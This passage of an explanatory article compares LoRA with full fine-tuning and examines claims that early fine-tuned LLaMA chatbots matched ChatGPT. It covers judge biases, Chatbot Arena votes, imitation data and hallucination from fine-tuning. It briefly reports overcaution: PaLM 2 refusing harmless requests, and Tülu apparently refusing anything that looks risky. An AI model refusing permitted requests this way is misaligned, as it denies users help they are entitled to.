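QLoRA nearly matched full fine-tuning on MMLU, the test that Dettmers and colleagues had relied on for LLaMA, but did much worse in mathematics and open-ended answers. On the mathematics test GSM8K, the untuned 7-billion-parameter model scored 12.0%. Full fine-tuning raised that score by 22 points, and QLoRA raised it by only 8.5. Averaged over all the tests, QLoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 5.3 points in the smallest model and 2.4 in the largest.

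Some of this shortfall probably came from the settings. Biderman and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same data, but kept the base model in 16 bits, searched for a good learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and set s to 2, instead of the 0.25 given by the settings suggested for QLoRA. LoRA then matched full fine-tuning on MMLU and, at rank 256, on GSM8K, although it needed four passes through the data instead of two. Even at rank 16 it did as well in conversation, within the margin of error, but that test has only 80 questions and the margin is wide.

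They found larger differences when they trained Llama 2 specifically for code or mathematics. In one set of runs they used instruction tuning, and in another they continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of raw code or mathematical web pages.

| Training | Test | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding instructions, four passes | HumanEval | 35.8 | 41.7 | 49.8 | 47.0 |
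| Maths instructions, four passes | GSM8K | 58.0 | 62.4 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| Raw code | HumanEval | 16.2 | 19.6 | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Mathematical web pages | GSM8K | 15.8 | 16.3 | 20.2 | 29.3 |

With instruction data, an adapter with a high enough rank closes most or all of the gap with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on coding instructions reached 49.7% after eight passes over the data. With billions of tokens of raw text, no tested rank was enough. An adapter would need 10 to 100 times the usual rank to reproduce most of the change that full fine-tuning on raw code made to the weights, though a simpler change might have worked as well.

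Thinking Machines attributes the pattern to how much an adapter can store. It trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models using adapters with ranks from 1 to 512, choosing the best learning rate for each. On instruction and reasoning datasets, high-rank adapters improved at the same pace as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters did too at first, but then fell behind, apparently because they could store no more.

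Thinking Machines' figures allow a rough calculation. Memorising a dataset takes about one bit per token, and a network can store about two bits per parameter. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, rank-256 adapters on every layer have 0.7 billion parameters, enough to store 1.4 billion bits. Memorising twenty billion tokens of raw code would take more than ten times that, while Alpaca's 4.4 million tokens would fit into rank-1 adapters. A model can learn something useful without memorising its data, so this overstates the capacity needed, and Thinking Machines say they can't yet forecast exactly where adapters fall behind. But the calculation suggests that the datasets behind the first LLaMA chatbots were small enough for adapters, and that adapters are a poor way to teach a model a large body of new material.

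Reinforcement learning needs even less adapter capacity. In the version Thinking Machines tested, the model attempts a problem and the only feedback is whether its answer was right, which is at most about one bit per attempt. Ten thousand maths problems with 32 attempts each give at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the same Llama has about 3 million parameters. In their experiments, rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning.

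LoRA's performance depends on where the adapters go, the learning rate and the batch size. Thinking Machines confirmed that adapters on attention alone do worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers, even with as many parameters. They found that LoRA works best with about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, and that large batches sometimes hurt it more than they hurt full fine-tuning, whatever its rank. LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate. Biderman and colleagues found no learning rate besides the best one that came within 10% of LoRA's top result, whereas full fine-tuning had two or three. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) also lists this sensitivity among the remaining differences between the methods.

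Claims of parity with full fine-tuning also deserve some suspicion. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that earlier studies often picked their best model on the same data they used to report its score, and rarely checked whether differences were statistically significant. It also cites a comparison on more than 100 tasks, using an older and much smaller model, in which LoRA averaged about two points below full fine-tuning.

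Besides costing less, adapters tend to preserve more of the model's existing abilities. After training on raw code, the fully fine-tuned Llama 2 averaged 54.5% on three tests of common sense and science, while the rank-256 LoRA version averaged 61.7%. There was almost no difference in mathematics. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA forgets less even when it has learned the new task equally well, so the advantage doesn't come only from learning less. However, the LoRA models forgot more than the fully fine-tuned ones when the learning rate was high enough.

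## Did the first fine-tuned models match ChatGPT?

Between March and May 2023, the makers of Alpaca, Vicuna and Guanaco each reported that a fine-tuned LLaMA matched or nearly matched one of OpenAI's models. They gave their chatbots everyday requests and had people or GPT-4 compare the answers. On exams with fixed answers, similar models did much worse, and fine-tuning the largest LLaMA closed only a small part of the gap.

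### The first claims of parity

Taori and colleagues tested Alpaca against text-davinci-003 on requests that the Self-Instruct team had collected for evaluation, such as writing emails and social media posts. Alpaca's five student authors chose the better answer to each request without knowing which model had written it. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. With only 179 comparisons, luck can easily shift a win rate by seven points in either direction. The test also used an older model than ChatGPT for comparison.

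Wang and colleagues later got a much lower figure against the same opponent. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA they trained on Alpaca's data won only 21% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge. About a third of AlpacaEval's requests come from the set the Alpaca team used, so the change of judge probably explains part of the difference. The students may have recognised their own model's style, or missed errors that GPT-4 caught.

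For Vicuna, LMSYS had GPT-4 write the test as well as grade it. GPT-4 produced 80 questions in eight categories, including roleplay, coding and rough estimates of unknown quantities. It then compared two chatbots' answers side by side, scoring each out of ten for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Vicuna's 13-billion-parameter model got 638 points in total, 92% of ChatGPT's 693. LMSYS put "90%* ChatGPT Quality" in the announcement's title, with the asterisk leading to a note that called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer at least as good as ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions.

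The scoring scale made the models look closer than they were. The untuned 13-billion-parameter LLaMA can barely follow a request, yet it scored 513 points when GPT-4 compared it with Vicuna, 74% of ChatGPT's total. A model's score also depended on which model it was compared with. Vicuna scored 638 when compared with ChatGPT and 704 when compared with Alpaca.

Dettmers and colleagues reported that the largest Guanaco reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on the same 80 questions, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. They had noticed that GPT-4 gives a higher score to whichever answer comes first, so they ran every comparison in both orders. The 99.3% is the average of 101.9% when Guanaco's answer came first and 96.7% when ChatGPT's did.

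They also had GPT-4 pick winners and converted the results to Elo ratings. Guanaco 65B was rated 1022, ChatGPT 966 and GPT-4 1348. The Elo formula turns these into expected scores for Guanaco:

against ChatGPT: 1 / (1 + 10^((966 − 1022) / 400)) = 0.58

against GPT-4: 1 / (1 + 10^((1348 − 1022) / 400)) = 0.13

By this measure, Guanaco was ahead of ChatGPT but would win only about one contest in eight against GPT-4, OpenAI's best model. Ratings from humans who judged the same 80 questions imply that it would win 65% of contests against ChatGPT and 29% against GPT-4. However, the human raters also ranked the smallest Guanaco, with 7 billion parameters, third out of eight chatbots and well above ChatGPT, while GPT-4 as judge ranked it last. The small model scored 36.6% on MMLU, where ChatGPT gets about 70%. Either the human raters were unreliable or the questions required very little knowledge.

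On a larger set of 953 requests from Open Assistant, with GPT-4 as the judge, ChatGPT scored slightly higher than Guanaco 65B, 1015 to 1008. Dettmers and colleagues reported the 99.3% figure in the same abstract where they warned that chatbot benchmarks were not trustworthy.

### "We have no moat"

Some people took these results to mean that the big companies had already lost their lead. On 4 May, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published a leaked Google memo in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Fortune (2023) identified the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google who had circulated it inside the company in early April. Sernau thought neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat (a lasting advantage that competitors can't easily copy), because the best open models were "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT" and cost almost nothing to improve.

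Sernau's argument relied heavily on LoRA. An adapter cost about $100 to train, and people could build on each other's work, with one group adding instruction tuning and another adding dialogue or reasoning. He expected these small improvements to add up until they outweighed the advantage of a bigger model. He thought Google's giant models would slow it down, because retraining one from scratch discards the improvements added to it. He also doubted that customers would pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good.

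The memo's evidence was weaker than its conclusion. Sernau himself called Vicuna's evaluation method "suspect". He wrote that real people couldn't tell ChatGPT from Koala, a LLaMA chatbot from Berkeley, because users preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time. But that figure counts every tie in Koala's favour, and he acknowledged that ChatGPT was slightly ahead. His strongest evidence was that people preferred Open Assistant's chatbot 48.3% of the time and ChatGPT 51.7%. Patel and Ahmad said that they and other researchers they had asked disagreed with the memo.

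### The same models on six tests

Wang and colleagues checked such claims, including those for Vicuna and for LIMA, a LLaMA model tuned on only 1,000 examples. They fine-tuned LLaMA on each of 12 instruction datasets and on two mixtures. The better mixture combined seven datasets: Flan V2, Dolly, Open Assistant, GPT4-Alpaca, ShareGPT, a set of worked step-by-step solutions, and Code-Alpaca, a coding version of Alpaca's data. They fully fine-tuned all four LLaMA sizes on this mixture and called the resulting models Tülu.

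This came close to testing Sernau's argument because it pooled the work of several independent projects, but it did so in a single training run rather than by stacking adapters.

Four of the six tests were MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and AlpacaEval. The fifth, Big-Bench Hard, has 23 difficult tasks, mostly reasoning. The sixth, TyDi QA, consists of questions in 11 languages, each about a passage that contains the answer. The scores below are percentages, and the last column gives the share of the gap closed, calculated with the formula.

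| Test | LLaMA 65B | Tülu 65B | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Share of gap with ChatGPT closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 58.7 | 59.2 | 67.9 | 82.4 | 5% |
| GSM8K | 50.0 | 59.0 | 76.0 | 92.5 | 35% |
| Big-Bench Hard | 58.1 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 88.0 | Gap grew |
| TyDi QA | 56.8 | 56.6 | 51.9 | 70.8 | No gap to close |
| HumanEval, ten attempts | 46.9 | 49.4 | 88.4 | 94.1 | 6% |
| AlpacaEval | not tested | 61.8 | 83.6 | 93.5 | unknown |
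| Average | | 56.7 | 72.3 | 86.9 | |

Fine-tuning closed much of the gap only in school mathematics. In coding, ChatGPT solved nearly twice as many problems as Tülu. The small gain on MMLU became a loss when Wang and colleagues put five solved examples before each question, with the untuned LLaMA scoring 63.3% and Tülu 60.8%. Their figures show both Tülu and the untuned LLaMA ahead of ChatGPT on TyDi QA, although they write that Tülu trails ChatGPT on every test.

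The paper's abstract gives higher figures, with the best model in each evaluation reaching an average of 87% of ChatGPT's performance and 73% of GPT-4's. These averages use the top score on each test, and no single model achieved them all. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on ShareGPT did best in code, with 56.2%, while the one trained only on human-written data did best on GSM8K, with 60.0%. Tülu 65B alone averages 78% of ChatGPT's performance and 65% of GPT-4's.

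Most of that 78% was there before any fine-tuning. On the five tests with fixed answers, the untuned 65-billion-parameter LLaMA averaged 54.1, or 77% of ChatGPT's 70.1, and fine-tuning raised it by only 1.6 points. Smaller models gained more:

| LLaMA size | Untuned average | Tülu average | Share of gap with ChatGPT closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 26.7 | 36.2 | 22% |
| 13B | 33.6 | 42.9 | 26% |
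| 33B | 47.6 | 52.5 | 22% |
| 65B | 54.1 | 55.7 | 10% |

Still, moving to the next larger base model improved results more than fine-tuning on all seven datasets together. The untuned 33-billion-parameter model did better than the tuned 13-billion one, and the untuned 65-billion model did better than the tuned 33-billion one.

A better base model of the same size also helped a lot. Among the models of about 7 billion parameters that Wang and colleagues trained on this mixture, Llama 2's average score was more than twice OPT's. At 13 billion parameters, switching from LLaMA to Llama 2 raised the average from 45.2 to 52.9. These models differ in more than the amount of text they trained on, so the comparison can't show exactly what made Llama 2 better. The fine-tuning data mattered a lot too, since the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA averaged from 20.9 to 45.2 depending on the dataset. But good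 data couldn't make up for a weak base model, which is evidence against Sernau's hope that quick work on small models would overcome their disadvantage.

Eighteen researchers and students also compared answers from Tülu 65B and ChatGPT to 332 requests. They said whether each answer was acceptable and which one they preferred, and they could search the web to check answers. They too found that ChatGPT was clearly better, so people can see the gap in open-ended answers, at least when they are careful and know the field.

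### Easy questions

A test can't distinguish two models if both answer nearly every question well. LMSYS had raised this problem with the Self-Instruct requests that the Alpaca team used, because the best chatbots already answered them so well that people struggled to see a difference.

LMSYS's own 80 questions had a similar problem, and in June the team introduced a harder set in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. MT-Bench also has 80 questions, but people wrote them, and each has a follow-up. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then asks the model to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. The table shows how often each model won against the others in the test, in per cent:

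| Category | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Vicuna 13B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 72.2 | 53.8 | 47.5 | 10.1 |
| Science and engineering | 76.6 | 52.8 | 47.0 | 6.8 |
| Writing | 61.2 | 50.9 | 39.7 | 15.1 |
| Roleplay | 67.9 | 60.6 | 39.2 | 15.1 |
| Coding | 56.3 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 2.1 |
| Extracting information | 66.2 | 48.8 | 29.2 | 9.3 |
| Reasoning | 49.3 | 32.6 | 20.1 | 7.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.1 | 63.8 | 18.0 | 7.5 |

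Vicuna was 6 points behind GPT-3.5 in the humanities and 46 points behind in mathematics, so a test that consists mainly of essays and explanations will make the two look similar. A test that stops after the first answer will too. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) reports that GPT-4's grade for Vicuna fell from 6.81 out of ten on the opening questions to 5.96 on the follow-ups, while its grade for GPT-3.5 fell only from 8.08 to 7.81.

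### Judges who like long answers

AlpacaEval had a different problem, which was that its rankings could conflict with tests of knowledge, coding and math. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on ShareGPT won 70.5% of its AlpacaEval comparisons and Tülu 65B won 61.8%, even though Tülu scored 10 points higher on MMLU, 15 higher in code and 32 higher on GSM8K. Answer length may partly explain the conflict, because models trained on ShareGPT's long answers also write long answers.

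Wang and colleagues counted the unique tokens in each model's answers. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, this count had a correlation of 0.96 with the win rate. They then built a dummy judge that always chose the answer with more unique tokens. Its win rates accounted for 91% of the variation between models in the win rates from GPT-4's judgments.

This doesn't prove that GPT-4 scored answers only on word count, since a model that writes long, varied answers may also write better ones. The Vicuna team tested the simplest kind of padding. They took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding information, and put the new list in front of the old one. GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude v1 preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, but GPT-4 did so in only two, so it can usually spot plain repetition. An answer that makes ten different points,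 some of them wrong or irrelevant, is harder to judge, and it is much closer to what a weak model trained on ChatGPT's long answers would write.

GPT-4 also graded mathematics poorly. The team gave it LLaMA's and Vicuna's answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. It could often solve the same problems by itself, but the answers it was shown misled it. When it first solved each problem separately and then used its solution as a reference, it failed in three trials.

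The order of the answers mattered most when the answers were similar. The team had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked GPT-4 to compare the two answers. When they swapped the order, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. To correct for this, they asked GPT-4 twice, once in each order, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

It is less clear whether models favour their own answers when they act as judges. Compared with human judges, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude gave itself a 25% higher one, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The team thought it had too little data to decide. Dettmers and colleagues found a bigger difference for GPT-4, which was rated 1348 when it was the judge and 1176 when people were.

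The Vicuna team concluded that GPT-4 was a reasonable substitute for human judges. When both picked a winner, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. But GPT-4's agreement with humans fell from nearly 100% when the two models were far apart in quality to about 70% when they were close. GPT-4 is therefore least reliable for judging whether two models are equally good, which is what these projects used it for.

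### Test questions in the training data

A model may also do well on a test because its training data included the questions, which developers call contamination. This can happen by accident, because benchmarks are on the web and training text comes largely from the web. The score then overstates the model's ability because it partly reflects memorization.

Dettmers and colleagues searched Guanaco's training conversations for anything resembling the 80 Vicuna questions and found no overlap, so contamination of the fine-tuning data doesn't explain Guanaco's 99.3% score. Outsiders couldn't run the same check on Vicuna because its makers never released the conversations they trained it on.

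In the Tülu study, Wang and colleagues could not rule out that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT or GPT-4 on large parts of the tests, because it had not published its training data. If it had, Tülu would be closer to them in real ability than the scores suggest. They still thought the gap was real, because it also appeared when people and GPT-4 compared answers to open-ended questions, where memorising helps less.

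A milder version of the problem is training data that resembles the test without containing it. Flan V2, for example, looks a lot like MMLU. Dettmers and colleagues found that a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on Flan V2 scored 63.9% on MMLU, slightly above Guanaco's 62.2%. In conversation, the Flan V2 model got 48.4% of ChatGPT's score and Guanaco got 99.3%, so which model looks better depends on the test.

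### Votes from the public

*Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a website, opened by LMSYS in late April 2023, that avoided some of these problems. A visitor typed any request and got answers from two anonymous models. The visitor could continue the conversation or vote for the better model, and the site revealed the names only after the vote. LMSYS calculated Elo ratings from the votes. The site had no fixed set of questions to memorise, and no model acted as judge.

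LMSYS's Chatbot Arena at first ranked only open models, and Vicuna led with a rating of 1169 after a week and 4,700 votes. LMSYS then added three proprietary models. In its *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023), GPT-4 led with 1274, followed by Claude v1 with 1224 and GPT-3.5, ChatGPT's own model, with 1155. Vicuna, though unchanged, fell to 1083 because it now faced stronger opponents, and the team acknowledged "a substantial gap". Excluding ties, GPT-4 won 82% of its contests with Vicuna and 79% of those with GPT-3.5, so Vicuna did almost as well against GPT-4 as GPT-3.5 did.

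By 19 June the site had 42,000 votes. LMSYS published the ratings next to GPT-4's grades on MT-Bench and the MMLU scores, which makes it possible to compare the share of the gap that Vicuna closed on each:

| Measure | LLaMA 13B | Vicuna 13B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Share of gap closed with GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena rating | 826 | 1061 | 1130 | 1227 | 77% / 59% |
| MT-Bench grade | 2.61 | 6.39 | 7.94 | 8.99 | 71% / 59% |
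| MMLU | 47.0 | 52.1 | 70.0 | 86.4 | 22% / 13% |

The public's ratings broadly agreed with GPT-4's, and both indicated that fine-tuning had closed most of the gap with GPT-3.5. On MMLU, the same model closed less than a quarter of the gap. Similarly, when the Vicuna team trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on just 3,000 selected conversations, its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, but its MMLU score rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%. Researchers at Berkeley argued around the same time that such models mostly learn ChatGPT's style.

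Even on conversation alone, the fine-tuned models didn't match GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in the Arena. Vicuna's June rating implies it would win about 40% of contests with GPT-3.5 and 28% with GPT-4. The 33-billion-parameter Guanaco, which had beaten ChatGPT in its makers' tests, had a rating of 1065, which implies a 41% win rate against GPT-3.5. Alpaca's 13-billion-parameter version had a rating of 930, which implies 24% against GPT-3.5.

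Vicuna finished ahead of one proprietary model, the chat version of Google's PaLM 2, partly because PaLM 2 refused many requests, including harmless ones. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023) acknowledges that casual users punish a refusal more than a subtle mistake, which helps a model that confidently makes things up. Visitors also asked few hard questions, and most visitors could not have judged the answers to them. LMSYS thought Vicuna could match GPT-4 on easy questions.

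The December update, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), switched the Arena's ratings from Elo to the Bradley-Terry model. Elo ratings change after every vote, so the same votes in a different order give slightly different ratings. That suits chess players, whose skill changes, but not models with fixed weights. Bradley-Terry uses the same formula for the chance of winning but finds the ratings that best fit all the votes at once. By December the Arena had more than 130,000 votes, and one of the two best open models was a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters.

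The site later became so important that developers tested models there before releasing them. By April 2025 it had evaluated more than 400 models and run over 300 pre-release evaluations, according to LMArena's *The first Chatbot Arena Leaderboard (May 2023)* (2025). The site's importance gave companies a reason to tune models for voters' tastes, as Meta did with the version of Llama 4 that it entered that month.

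### Correcting for length

The length problem also affects human votes. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reanalyses the MT-Bench votes and reports that answer length correlated strongly with winning for both human judges and GPT-4. People may find longer answers more useful, or they may take length as a sign of effort and knowledge.

AlpacaEval's makers later added a correction, and Chatbot Arena introduced a similar one that also covers formatting. The idea is to estimate how much of a win comes from length and then subtract it. In a simplified form, the log-odds that model A beats model B are

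log(p / (1 − p)) = q + b × d

where p is A's chance of winning, q is A's advantage in everything except length, d is how much longer A's answer is, and b is how strongly the judge responds to length. Fitting this to many comparisons gives q and b, and setting d to zero gives the win rate that A would have if both answers were equally long.

Suppose A wins 70% of the time, so its log-odds are 0.85, and the fit attributes 0.60 of that to length. The remaining 0.25 corresponds to a win rate of 56%, so A is still better, but by much less than it seemed. The correction can go too far when the extra length is useful, because it discounts fuller explanations along with padding.

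Newer judges still need such corrections. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) puts the effect of length at 10–20% and recommends adjusting for it and choosing a judge from a different model family than the model it judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that the preference for long answers varies between model families, so a correction that works for one company's judge may not work for another's. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tests judges that handle both images and text, models were swayed even more by wordy answers than by a change in the order, and they still tended to score their own answers higher.

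## What did copying ChatGPT's answers teach, and what did it leave out?

Vicuna came much closer to GPT-3.5 in public votes than on MMLU, so copying ChatGPT's answers evidently teaches a LLaMA model some things much better than others. In May 2023, a group at Berkeley published an experiment that tested which things it teaches well. Seven of the eight researchers had built Koala, the chatbot that Sernau thought people couldn't tell from ChatGPT, so they were partly checking their own method.

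### Good ratings and flat exam scores

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMAs and GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, on ChatGPT's answers. They also varied the amount of training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, so they could compare the effect of more imitation data with that of a better base model.

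The data for broad imitation, all free from the web, consisted of about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat service Discord. The requests were varied, as the wording of each overlapped on average 8% with that of the most similar other request, compared with 61% in SuperNI.

The team then paid 71 crowd workers to compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new requests, without saying which was which. Three workers rated each pair, and the majority decided. The workers judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, which surprised the researchers. Like the Koala figure in Sernau's memo, this one counts ties in the imitator's favour. GPT-4's ratings were similar but favoured ChatGPT slightly more. The workers' ratings cost about $5,000, more than eight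 times as much as making Alpaca.

More imitation data soon stopped improving the ratings, and it never improved the benchmark scores. On every benchmark tested, including MMLU and HumanEval, the models trained on the broad data did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. Scores rose steadily with the size of the base model.

### How closely the models copied ChatGPT's style

To explain the good ratings, Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the answers resembled ChatGPT's in form. ChatGPT's own answers to the same request vary, so they used the similarity between two of them as a rough upper limit. The last column shows the share of the gap closed in style, calculated with the same formula as for test scores.

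| Measure | Untuned LLaMA | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT did | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| Writes a summary paragraph where ChatGPT did | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% | 87% |
| Overlap in words with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 77% |
| Correlation in length with ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 94% |
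| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

The authoritative tone was there after the first 20 million tokens, well before the models had learned when to use a list.

An imitation model's answer can resemble ChatGPT's and still be wrong. When asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, both models wrote an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly right, but the imitation model's was wrong throughout. For example, it claimed that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when REINFORCE has no critic. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject is unlikely to notice such errors.

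The researchers also left coding requests out of the human ratings because crowd workers couldn't check the answers reliably. Coding was one of Vicuna's weaker categories in LMSYS's tests, so the 70% figure probably overstates how well the imitation models perform.

Refusals were also easy to copy. The more ChatGPT answers the models trained on, the less toxic text they produced, because they learned to decline the same kinds of requests. Wang and colleagues found that some tuned models produced even less of it than ChatGPT. On prompts meant to provoke hate speech, the untuned 13-billion-parameter LLaMA produced toxic text 82.6% of the time, ChatGPT 27.7%, and Tülu only 0.1%. They suspected that Tülu had learned to refuse anything that looked risky, whereas OpenAI's models weigh refusal against being helpful.

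### Broad and narrow imitation

Natural Questions is a test of short factual questions, such as the name of the bird in *The Lion King* (Zazu). Gudibande and colleagues used it to compare the broad dataset with a narrow one. For the narrow dataset they took ten questions and answers from the benchmark's validation set and showed ChatGPT five of them at a time, asking for more of the same kind. This produced 6,000 examples. The scores are in per cent:

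| LLaMA size | Untuned | Broad imitation | Narrow imitation | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 | 31 |
| 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 | 31 |

For the 13-billion-parameter model, the shares of the gap closed are

narrow imitation: (27 − 20) / (31 − 20) = 64%

broad imitation: (15 − 20) / (31 − 20) = −45%

Broad imitation widened the gap from 11 points to 16, which is why its share is negative. With the 7-billion-parameter model, narrow imitation closed 36% of the gap and broad imitation widened it by half.

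Tens of thousands of real conversations lowered the model's score, while 6,000 short examples raised it. These narrow examples can't have contained many of the facts in the test, so they probably helped mostly by teaching the model what kind of answer to give. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches a reference answer, usually a few words long. A model that has learned from ShareGPT to write paragraphs can be marked wrong even when it gives the right fact. The researchers attributed the lower scores to a conflict between conversational training data and the benchmarks. ChatGPT is also conversational, so its 31% may understate what it knows.

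The paper is inconsistent about whether the test included three solved examples or none. Solved examples would have shown every model the expected form of answer. Without them, a score could change because the form of the answers changed. So the fall from 20 to 15 and the rise to 27 are equally weak evidence that the model lost or gained knowledge.

### Drawing out knowledge, or teaching a model to guess

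Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that modest fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on them. Meta pretrained the two LLaMA models on a trillion tokens, about 6,700 times as many as in the largest imitation dataset. They thought imitation data would have to be far more varied and much closer to pretraining data in scale for a model to match ChatGPT in every area.

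This leads to nearly the opposite of Sernau's conclusion about moats. On this account, a company that has pretrained a much better model is fairly safe from imitators. Companies that use someone else's base model and rely on their own fine-tuning data are vulnerable, because a competitor with an equally good base model can copy the result.

John Schulman of OpenAI and others have warned that imitating a better model might teach a model to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as if they were facts. Suppose ChatGPT correctly names the founder of an obscure company, and LLaMA never learned the name in pretraining. Training on that answer makes LLaMA more likely to produce the name, but it may also make LLaMA more likely to answer similar questions with a confident guess. LLaMA should have answered "I don't know", but the data doesn't contain that answer because ChatGPT had the correct one. If this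 is correct, the problem gets worse as the imitated model gets better, because more of its answers contain facts that LLaMA lacks.

In 2023 this was a conjecture. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested it on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, with questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They first had to work out which answers the model already knew. For each question they used ten different prompts, and for each prompt they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, which makes 170 answers. They sorted the facts into four groups:

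- **Highly known:** the most likely answer was right with every prompt.
- **Maybe known:** it was right with some prompts.
- **Weakly known:** only random samples were ever right.
- **Unknown:** none of the 170 answers was right. This group made up 36% of the facts.

Then they fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. A simple formula fitted the results well:

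accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × k − 8.3 × u

Here k is the share of the dataset made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer in training, and u is the same share for unknown facts. If half the dataset is known and half unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6%, once the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones. If training continues until it has learned the unknown ones too, accuracy falls to about 36.4%, slightly below where it started.

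The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, so the harm from them came late. Accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly at its best point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes.

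The Berkeley team trained for one pass over its data and the Alpaca team for three. If LLaMA behaves like PaLM 2-S, neither team trained long enough to do much of this kind of damage, so the drop in Natural Questions scores has some other cause, such as the form of the answers.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". With the original answers, the model got 43.0% of the test questions right and 57.0% wrong at its best point in training. With the replacements, it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, or 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong. The replacements reduced errors by more than half, but the model also lost some correct answers.

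One result from Gekhman and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning affects more than style. Training on maybe-known facts gave a higher overall score than training on highly known ones, 43.6% against 40.5%, though the format was the same. The difference was largest on other maybe-known facts, where accuracy was 69.9% against 60.1%. The choice of examples therefore affects how reliably a model can use facts it only partly learned in pretraining. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta drew on this line of research for Llama 3, choosing instruction-tuning examples that matched what the model had learned in pretraining.

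### Two kinds of error

Two members of the Berkeley team returned to the question with Llama 2 in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposed that a model can't easily learn the right answers to unfamiliar training questions, so it learns what answers to such questions usually look like. When later given another unfamiliar question, it blindly guesses an answer of that kind.

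Researchers tested this by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one version of the training data, the correct answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C, while the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D. On new questions, the model favoured the right letter when the subject was familiar. As questions became less familiar, its predictions moved toward an even split between B and C.

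In a second experiment, with short trivia questions, the researchers trained the model to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions. It then output that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to training questions regardless of familiarity, the model output that answer about equally often for all test questions.

For unfamiliar questions, this supports Schulman's warning, but it doesn't explain why a model would start to get wrong what it used to get right. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) investigated those errors in Llama 3.1 and two Qwen models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, and tracked its accuracy on other known facts that were not in the training data. That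 accuracy reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained no unknown facts, it stayed at about 96%. The larger models showed the same trends.

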